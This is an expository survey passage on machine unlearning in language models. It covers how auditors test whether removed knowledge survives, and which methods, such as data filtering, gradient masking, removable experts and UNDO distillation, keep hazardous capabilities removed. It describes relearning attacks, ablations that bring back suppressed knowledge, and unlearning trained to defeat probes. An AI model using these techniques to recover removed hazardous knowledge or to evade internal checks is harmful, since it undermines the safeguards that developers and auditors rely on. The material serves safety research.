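To find out whether the retraining budget is too small, the auditor can try it on a model known to contain hidden knowledge. If retraining can't recover that knowledge, it is too weak to show that another model has unlearned anything. Deeb and Roger built such a test model by teaching Llama 3 invented birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it got 98 percent right. They then froze the first half and trained the second half to unlearn the birthdays, so whatever the first half had learned was still there. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, and fine-tuning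 on other birthdays brought it back to 83 percent.

The auditor should choose settings such as the learning rate and epoch using one part of the held-out facts, and measure the final score on another. Deeb and Roger picked the best learning rate and epoch using the test questions themselves, which tends to raise the score slightly.

A report on the test should include:

- the scores of the original, unlearned and never-taught models on V, before and after fine-tuning, with the number of questions
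- general ability before unlearning, after unlearning and after fine-tuning
- what the fine-tuning data contained and how the auditor checked it for overlap with V
- every attack and the range of settings, including attempts that failed
- the result of the same attack on a model with deliberately hidden knowledge

If the auditor had no never-taught model for comparison, they should state what they used instead. If the attack also failed on the model with hidden knowledge, the auditor should call the result inconclusive, however little it recovered from the unlearned model.

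## Auditing unlearning by examining the model's internals

An auditor can test for hidden knowledge indirectly, by trying to bring it back through relearning. With access to the weights, the auditor can also look for it inside the model.

Unlearning can leave the neurons that support an answer unchanged and strengthen others that cancel their effect. If one neuron adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and unlearning makes another subtract 5, the model stops answering "Paris", but weakening the second neuron can bring the answer back. Researchers look for such cases by comparing the weights before and after unlearning, measuring how much each neuron supports or opposes the answer, restoring features from before unlearning, or training a classifier on the activations.

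### What erasure leaves in the weights

In a large model, it is hard to tell which weights hold a given fact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying two-layer networks whose computation can be read directly from the weights. Each network learned to compute whether a set of true-or-false variables satisfies at least one of several clauses, such as "x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀". After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a clause and push the output toward "yes". Others push it toward "no", which prevents false positives. The pattern of weights on a clause's variables is the network's code for that clause.

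The researchers then used gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation to make the networks stop detecting a target clause while still detecting the others. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to detect the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause.

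| Erasure method | Distance from the original code (supporting neurons, opposing neurons) | Runs where training on other clauses brought the target back | Runs where training on all clauses did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000, 0.002 | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 0.004, 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1.013, 0.989 | 0% | 0% |

A distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means the two directions are unrelated. A clause counts as recovered if the network detects at least 80 percent of its cases within 60 epochs.

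Gradient ascent and task vectors hid the clause but left its encoding almost unchanged, though the weights may have shrunk, since the distance ignores their size. A distance near 1 doesn't prove deletion either, because a distilled network could encode the same clause in different neurons. The recovery results are better evidence, but the distilled networks may have been hard to teach. They relearned the clause in about 17 epochs when trained on it alone, but never when the data also contained the other clauses.

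Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for hidden knowledge in language models. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer as

influence = activation × (rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation).

A neuron's influence is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. If unlearning erases a fact, the positive influences should shrink. After most methods had made Llama-3.2-3B forget facts about celebrities, negative influence had grown more than positive influence had shrunk. The researchers call the neurons that come to oppose the answer "spurious unlearning neurons". Most of these neurons were in the queries and keys that determine where attention heads attend.

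These influences are estimates from gradients, so a more direct test is to ablate the opposing components and see whether the knowledge returns. Łucki and colleagues did a test of this kind when they removed 0.9 percent of an unlearned model's weights, and much of the knowledge returned.

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to gradient difference, an unlearning method. The penalty discouraged changes in the influence of neurons that oppose the answer. After the model was fine-tuned on a tenth of the forgotten facts, it got 14.8 percent of the rest right, compared with 48.1 percent without the penalty.

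The questions had three options, and the researchers had kept only those that the unlearned model got wrong. A model that had lost the facts and guessed again at random would get about a third right. The score of 48.1 percent therefore suggests that the model recovered knowledge, but the score of 14.8 percent doesn't show that the facts were deleted, because the model may have kept its old wrong answers. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, scores were between 13 and 33 percent for all the methods on this model, so they don't show that knowledge returned.

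### Why relearning undoes most erasures

Surprisingly, training on other clauses can bring back a clause that never appears in the data. Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. Erasure might be so shallow that almost any disturbance undoes it, or training on the other clauses might push the weights back toward their original values.

To decide between them, they took each neuron's weights on the variables of one clause. Let d₀ be the difference between the original and erased weights, and d_f the change during fine-tuning. They split d_f into a part along the line of d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

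parallel fraction = length of the part along d₀ / length of d_f.

After task vector erasure, the average fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every setting, including fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. Changes in random directions would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables, so random drift is a poor explanation. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original code.

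The fraction alone doesn't show that the weights moved back, because moving further away from the original along the same line would also give 1. The return of the clause shows that they did. The high values may also have a simpler explanation. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so training may tend to raise or lower their weights together. Erasure and fine-tuning would then move the weights along the same line even if the clauses shared no features.

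Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the forget set. Gradient ascent mostly changed activations along these components and barely changed them along the low-variance, or minor, components. Relearning often undid more than 90 percent of the change along the dominant components, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

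Their approximate theory gives the share of the change that relearning undoes along component k as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × T),

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. Suppose cT is 0.03. A component with a variance of 100 recovers by 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent, while one with a variance of 1 recovers by only 3 percent. Dominant components tend to carry patterns that many texts share, so training on some forgotten facts also pushes the activations for other facts back. Minor components carry details specific to one text, and the pushes from different texts largely cancel. The derivation assumes that training changes the network only slightly and in a nearly linear way.

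This suggests that unlearning should target the minor components. Xiao and colleagues do this by subtracting the average direction and the top few components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested the method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's relearning test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Unlearning method | MMLU | Forgotten facts, before relearning | After relearning |
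|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU on minor components | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| The same on minor components | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking makes the outputs of the neuron blocks unlike the original ones, and CIR removes common directions from each training update. Targeting minor components on its own hardly helped RMU, but combining it with MLP Breaking and CIR reduced the relearning gain from 17.0 to 5.7 points. Half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning, and the 20.2 percent score in the comparison is below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

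Subtracting 32 random directions instead of the top ones left the score after relearning at 37.6 percent, no better than subtracting none, which supports the choice of directions. But the results depend heavily on how many directions the method subtracts. On the biology questions, the score after relearning was 29.7 percent without the method, 36.7 percent when it subtracted two directions and 24.3 percent when it subtracted four.

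### Putting the old features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in image classifiers by restoring the features of a forgotten class. They define deletion as removing the class's representations from every layer, and suppression as leaving them in the middle layers but masking them at the output.

They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, which contains ten of ImageNet's classes. They then used 12 unlearning methods to remove birds from the first network and gas pumps from the second. The test works as follows:

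1. Use an SAE to split a layer's activations into features, and select the 20 or 40 that best distinguish the forgotten class.
2. Ablate these features in the original network to check them. This cut accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one.
3. Run the original and unlearned networks on the same image. In the unlearned one, replace each selected feature's value z_u with z_u + 10 × (z_o − z_u), where z_o is its value in the original.
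4. Pass the result through the unlearned network's remaining layers. If the network recognizes the class again, count the unlearning as suppression.

This raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80 percent for 8 of the 12 methods, in at least one of the three tested layers on both datasets. For one method, which trains on random labels, accuracy on birds rose from 0 to 100 percent. The four exceptions were Bad-T, CF-K, EU-K and SSD, although SSD regained up to 48 percent on birds and 39 percent on gas pumps.

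The third step limits what a success can show, because it supplies information from the original network. If a feature has a value of 3 in the original network and 0 in the unlearned one, the test sets it to 30, ten times the difference. A success shows that the later layers still turn these features into the right label, but not that the earlier layers still produce them, as they would if the knowledge were only suppressed.

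One of the eight methods starts again from the pretrained network and trains on every class except the forgotten one, yet restoration brought its accuracy on birds to 99.6 percent. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features from pretraining. That could explain why the network can still tell birds apart, but pretraining can't have taught it which of CIFAR-10's ten outputs means "bird". The very large restored values may have caused some of the result. Repeating the test without multiplying the original values by 10 would help settle this.

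A failure to restore the class is ambiguous too. EU-K, which resets and retrains some of the network's layers, scored zero throughout. If the reset layers come after the restored one, they can't use the old features, whether or not the earlier layers still produce them.

### Reading what the output hides

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) used linear probes to distinguish text that a model has memorized from similar control text that it hasn't. Because a probe trained on a single passage could succeed by recognizing that passage's words, they trained each probe on several memorized passages and their controls, then tested it on a passage it had not seen.

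In one experiment, a small transformer had memorized nine secrets. Editing its weights cut the probability of completing a secret from 0.978 to 0.00008, but the accuracy of a probe of its internals stayed at 1.000. Training the model to imitate one that had never memorized the secrets also stopped it from reciting them, but a probe still scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 on the model that had never memorized them. Probe accuracy also stayed at 1.000 when five published unlearning methods were tested on a separate model, but this is weaker evidence because that model held only one secret.

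An auditor can easily mistake a very low probe score for successful erasure. Rupa and Andy developed an unlearning method that makes memorized and ordinary text look alike along the direction the probe uses. Afterwards, a new probe on the last layer of Pythia-70M got every held-out passage wrong. This accuracy of zero doesn't show that the information was erased, because reversing the probe's answers makes them all correct.

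Yang and colleagues found something similar when they converted middle-layer activations directly into word probabilities. After unlearning by gradient difference, the right answer got a higher probability than a random wrong one only about 20 percent of the time in some later layers, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. Someone who picked the less likely of the two answers would therefore be right about 80 percent of the time.

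An auditor should report the larger of a probe's accuracy and one minus that accuracy. This raises the average score expected by chance, to 0.656 in a test with seven passages, so the auditor should compare the result with the same figure for probes trained on shuffled labels.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, examined how activations vary across many questions about a subject. For each question and answer, they subtracted the activations for the same text with the names changed, such as "Alex Ryden" for "Harry Potter". They averaged the differences within ten groups of questions, scaled each average to length 1, and calculated

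scatter = average squared distance between two groups = 2 − 2 × average cosine.

The scatter is 0 if all the groups point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles to each other. In all ten models, the scatter was lower for Harry Potter than for authors invented for a benchmark. In Llama-3-8B, for example, it was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the invented authors.

However, all the Harry Potter questions were about one fictional world, while the other 100 came from a collection about 200 authors. Questions about many people could produce more scatter even if the model could answer them all correctly. A fairer test would compare questions about one invented author with questions about one real author.

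The measures were unreliable after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues tested three models, five unlearning methods and three subjects, and compared the geometry with the success of four attacks:

- More scatter went with less recovery from examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). But a related measure of spread went with more recovery when the researchers steered the activations (+0.48). An auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether a high value is good or bad.
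- No measure predicted the success of membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to guess what was in its training data.
- Only the result for examples in the prompt was both statistically significant and stable when the researchers left out one run at a time. Even there, the examples raised accuracy by at most 8 percentage points in any unlearned model, so there was little recovery to predict.
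- After gradient ascent, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced none of the forgotten Harry Potter text, but its scatter fell from 0.53 to 0.28. By this measure, it seemed to know the subject better than before.

### From readable to usable

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a secret, but not that the model uses that information or that an attacker could extract the secret. Rupa and Andy's probes, for example, only classify a passage as memorized or not, which doesn't reveal its words.

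Some of what a probe detects may not come from learning. One study measured how much better a probe did on memorized passages than on a control comparison between two sets of unmemorized ones. In a Pythia-70M with random weights, the average advantage was 0.188, more than half of the trained model's 0.323. The random network's advantage disappeared by the last layer, so later layers give better evidence of learning.

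A more direct test is to remove what the probe detects. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of the trained model, the probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the memorized passages, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, which lowers a typical token's probability by about 11 percent. However, later layers partly rebuilt the signal, so self-repair may have hidden some of its importance. Munigety's name features similarly kept firing on reworded prompts while the effect of ablating them shrank.

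After one step of retraining on a secret, an edited model gave it with more than 90 percent probability. But that step also teaches the secret, and there was no comparison with a model that had never been taught it. The number of steps is also hard to interpret, because the unedited model needed two by the same measure even though it already knew the secret. Fifty steps on background text without the secret left its probability below 0.3 percent, although the secret was readable throughout.

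Information the model doesn't use can still be a risk, because fine-tuning can connect it to the output, just as it can connect a neuron whose output weight is zero. An auditor should therefore treat a successful probe as a reason to try harder to recover the knowledge.

A signal inside an unlearned model is much stronger evidence of usable knowledge if a model that was never taught the material lacks the signal, and if changing the signal changes the answers. The auditor could also remove whatever in the unlearned model seems to oppose the answer. If the answer returns without any training or values from the original model, the unlearned model must still contain the knowledge.

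A probe's failure to detect information is weak evidence that the information was deleted, especially if the unlearning method trained the model against probes. A later version of Rupa and Andy's method reduced a linear probe's accuracy to 0.548 in one middle layer. But another kind of classifier still reached 0.789 in that layer, and a linear probe on the last layer reached 0.929.

### When to look inside

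If a properly controlled relearning test recovers the knowledge, internal tests can help locate it but aren't needed to show that it survived unlearning. They are more useful when relearning fails, because the knowledge may still be present. Unlearning may have blocked each fact separately, or the model may have become hard to teach.

| Relearning test | Internal test | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
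| Knowledge returns | Any result | The unlearning suppressed at least some of it |
| Knowledge doesn't return | Finds a signal that a never-taught model lacks | Unresolved: try closer data, longer training and attacks aimed at that signal |
| Knowledge doesn't return | Finds the same signal in a never-taught model | The signal is not evidence of retained knowledge |
| Knowledge doesn't return | Finds nothing, but does find knowledge deliberately hidden in another model | Better evidence of deletion than either test alone, but not proof |

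The choice of internal test also depends on which models the auditor has. Comparing weights, influences or features requires the model from before unlearning, which an outside auditor may not be able to get. A probe requires only the unlearned model and examples of the material it was meant to unlearn, but a high score is hard to interpret without a comparison model that was never trained on that material.

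## Removing a capability so that it stays removed

Retraining brings back much of what ordinary unlearning methods hide, because the knowledge is still in the weights. A developer can avoid this by filtering documents on the dangerous subject out of the pretraining data. Data filtering is therefore the standard that other methods try to match. But the developer has to filter before training the model, and has to find nearly every relevant document. Other methods either work despite missed documents or can be applied to a finished model.

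### Choosing where knowledge goes

To prune a skill after ordinary training, a developer has to find the components responsible, which may also do other work. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead choose those components in advance. As training passes gradients backward through the network, they multiply them by a mask that depends on the training example. For a component v that feeds later components u,

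routed gradient at v = Σ over u of α(v, u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v.

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The network still uses all its components to make predictions, so the mask affects only which weights each example updates and how.

The researchers tested this method on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They added neurons, routed what the model learned from stories about forests and trees into them, and deleted them after training. Brief fine-tuning on other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion. When some forest stories were unlabeled, the method removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering the labeled ones out of the training data did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. When all forest stories were labeled, filtering resisted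 retraining best. The method also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with incomplete labels to an effect they call absorption. Neurons that have learned from labeled forest stories also help to predict unlabeled ones, which reduces the prediction errors on those stories and leaves the rest of the network less to learn from them. A rival method failed whenever any labels were missing, which supports this explanation. That method used separate blocks of neurons for labeled forest stories and all other stories, so the forest block could not help with unlabeled forest stories.

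Absorption can also take in harmless knowledge. In a larger model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, yet that entry also became associated with Oregon, Colorado and Texas. Deleting a dangerous subject might also remove useful related subjects.

The effect was modest in a model with 700 million parameters and fell far short of removing its knowledge of dangerous biology. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text and 1.69 on text about dangerous biology. After fine-tuning on ordinary text and retraining on two dangerous-biology documents, the remaining increases were 0.03 nats on ordinary text and 0.18 on dangerous biology. An increase of 0.18 nats lowers the probability of a typical token by about 17 percent.

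### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, such as 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. The weights in this part are the forget weights, and the others are the retain weights. The treatment of each text depends on its label:

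| Training text | Prediction uses | Weights the text may update |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | All weights | Forget weights only |
| Unlabeled | All weights | All weights |
| Labeled as safe | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |

For text on the unwanted subject, the developer calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the retain weights to zero before the update. The earlier version of the method blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients reaching other layers and left some retain weights open to updates. The developer also trains the network on safe text with the forget weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the forget weights to zero.

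Text on the unwanted subject that nobody has labeled can update the retain weights, so some knowledge leaks into them. To measure the leak, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

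965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 percent.

Leakage would be 100 percent by definition with filtering, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With deletion, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But the true figures may be higher, because a deletion can make a model assign extremely low probability to Spanish words without removing all its knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in this one.

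Absorption probably explains much of the low leakage. Unlabeled Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the forget weights than English text did. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the retain weights, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked there. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters.

They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In a relearning test, they measured how much retraining each version needed to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

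| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the masked model needed about two thirds as much text to relearn biology. This is good evidence that masking deleted the knowledge, although the small difference from the first filter may reflect a slightly weaker model. Masking needed 5 to 6 percent more compute to reach the same performance on general topics.

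A developer can also keep the forget weights for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Filtering, by contrast, gives only one fixed set of capabilities per training run, as Anthropic points out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several modules that the developer can switch on or off separately. According to AE Studio, where most of the team works, one such model can approximate several separately filtered models. The team tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and calls the research preliminary.

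### How durable filtering is

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested training data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A less strict filter sent flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which let about half of them through. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

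The researchers attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defenses applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring back the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

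WMDP scores can overestimate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, well above random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

Even 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data would limit a real attacker more than computing would, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. The argument is reasonable for specialist knowledge that is hard to collect, but weak for anything an attacker can download in bulk.

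Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Two other teams removed toxic or harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training, some of their models resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be toxic or willing to help with a crime without such knowledge.

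### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

Masking and filtering both require a new pretraining run. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, presented REX, which starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favors most on hazardous text compared with general text. Copy them to make eight new experts, and weaken the originals.
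2. Train the model further. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. General text updates only the original experts and the router, and can't use the new experts.
3. During this training, add penalties that teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the new experts, then use RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge in the remaining weights.

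To fine-tune the model before release, a developer first puts the new experts back, then deletes them again afterwards. Any hazardous knowledge that fine-tuning strengthens should collect mostly in those experts. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
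| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Previous row, after fine-tuning with the new experts in place | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Same starting model, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, after the same fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize that fine-tuning Qwen3.5 with the new experts in place raised its score from 32.4 to only 42.8 percent. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0 percent reached without them is a better guide to what happens after release. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning without the new experts raised the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. Deleting the experts therefore seems to have had a lasting effect, while RMU seems only to have suppressed the rest of the capability.

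The fine-tuning also used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. Jin and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on data about the hazardous subject, which an attacker would use. They did show that it matters which experts are deleted. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9 percent.

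The method reduced Qwen3.5's general MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Across the three models, biology and health questions made up 15 percent of MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the loss. Much of the damage was therefore to neighboring subjects.

### Copying the behavior into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why matching a safe model's behavior isn't enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then used distillation, training two students to imitate the English-only model. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

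Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean as well as English text. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual weights relearned it much faster than the other, which learned at about the same speed as the English-only teacher. The result was similar for arithmetic, where addition and subtraction were the skills to keep and multiplication and division were the ones to remove.

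A developer can first suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then distill the resulting model into a student with random weights. This works even if the teacher still contains the skill, because the student is trained only to match the teacher's outputs. If one neuron in the teacher supports an answer and another cancels it, the student can match their combined output without forming either neuron, so it doesn't acquire the hidden ability.

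The student can still learn whatever appears in the teacher's outputs. On arithmetic, distillation worked less well after RMU, which left the teacher with 6.8 percent accuracy on the unwanted skills and only 62 percent on the wanted ones. It worked better after a method that trains the teacher to be maximally uncertain on unwanted questions, which left 1.3 percent accuracy on the unwanted skills and 80 percent on the wanted ones.

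Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The student's starting weights are

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N,

where N is random noise of the kind used to start training a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains noise at 6 percent of the usual scale. If both settings are 1, nothing of the old model remains. Distillation continues until the student regains 95 percent of the teacher's performance on wanted skills, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

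Raising α slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair, while β mattered much less. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent of the compute for that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. This saves compute for a developer who already has an unfiltered model, but one who has yet to train can avoid most of a second training run by filtering the data first.

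The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but general performance on MMLU fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015 percent of the pretraining data. That is plausible, but they did not test it with a longer distillation.

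### Moving the weights away from the original

UNDO's damage also moves the weights away from the original model's. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that this distance helps predict whether unlearned data will return. They made small image classifiers forget 500 photographs of airplanes, choosing unusual ones because a classifier can recognize a typical airplane without having trained on that photograph.

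Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten photographs to about 50 percent, the same as for a network that had never seen them. Fine-tuning on only the other training images then raised it to nearly 100 percent. The network that had never seen the forgotten photographs stayed at about 50 percent, so the other images could not have taught the answers. Fine-tuning on new images instead of the original training images restored less of the accuracy.

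The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short distance, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried two ways of moving them further:

- Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the data to keep.
- Distance regularization minimizes L_retain(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖, where L_retain is the loss on the data to keep, θ₀ is the original set of weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards distance.

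Both methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones, but were among the least accurate on test images. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes a similar approach, repeatedly mixing a model's weights with random ones.

As in Kodama and colleagues' small networks, a large change in a model's weights can't by itself prove that a capability was removed, because different neurons could hold the same knowledge. An auditor should therefore still run a relearning test on such a model.

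### What lasting removal can't prevent

A model can use knowledge from its prompt even if none is left in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. The researchers note that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help. That is less reassuring when the difficult part is combining many documents, which a capable model could do.

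A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. One reply to this objection, in a LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, is that a model might have to read millions of tokens of virology to rebuild the knowledge. That would make misuse slower and more expensive, but the protection will shrink as models get better at learning from their prompts.

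The small size of the test models is another reason for caution. Most of the evidence for masking and UNDO comes from models with at most 254 million parameters, which are too weak for direct tests of dangerous skills. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest of these had only 64 million parameters. REX used much larger models but a weaker test of durability.

Every method also depends on someone deciding what to remove. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was right about only 44 percent of the documents it flagged at a setting that caught 98 percent of hazardous documents. Absorption makes missed documents less harmful, and UNDO needs few labels, but neither determines which parts of virology a doctor should be able to ask about. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) combines gradient routing with automatic grouping of the training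 text by meaning, which could reduce labeling work, but the developer would still have to choose which groups to remove.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Evidence that removal lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Pretraining data, before training | Under 1% of training compute; 8 to 9% of documents under the strict filter | Strong resistance through 10,000 steps of hazardous fine-tuning, at 6.9 billion parameters |
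| Gradient routing | Pretraining data and control of training | Worse general performance as more text is routed | Better than filtering with incomplete labels in a tiny model; modest effect at 700 million parameters |
| Selective gradient masking | Same as gradient routing | 5 to 6% more compute | Relearning as slow as with strict filtering, at 254 million parameters |
| Removable experts | A finished mixture-of-experts model, with hazardous and general text | Further training; 5 points of MMLU in Qwen3.5 | Partial return after ordinary fine-tuning; no test with hazardous data |
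| Distillation with UNDO | A finished model and much of its pretraining data | 60 to 80% of full retraining at the strongest setting | Equal to perfect filtering at 100 million parameters; less clear advantage at 2 billion |
| Weight-space regularization | A finished model and the data to keep | Lower test accuracy | Strong resistance in small image classifiers |
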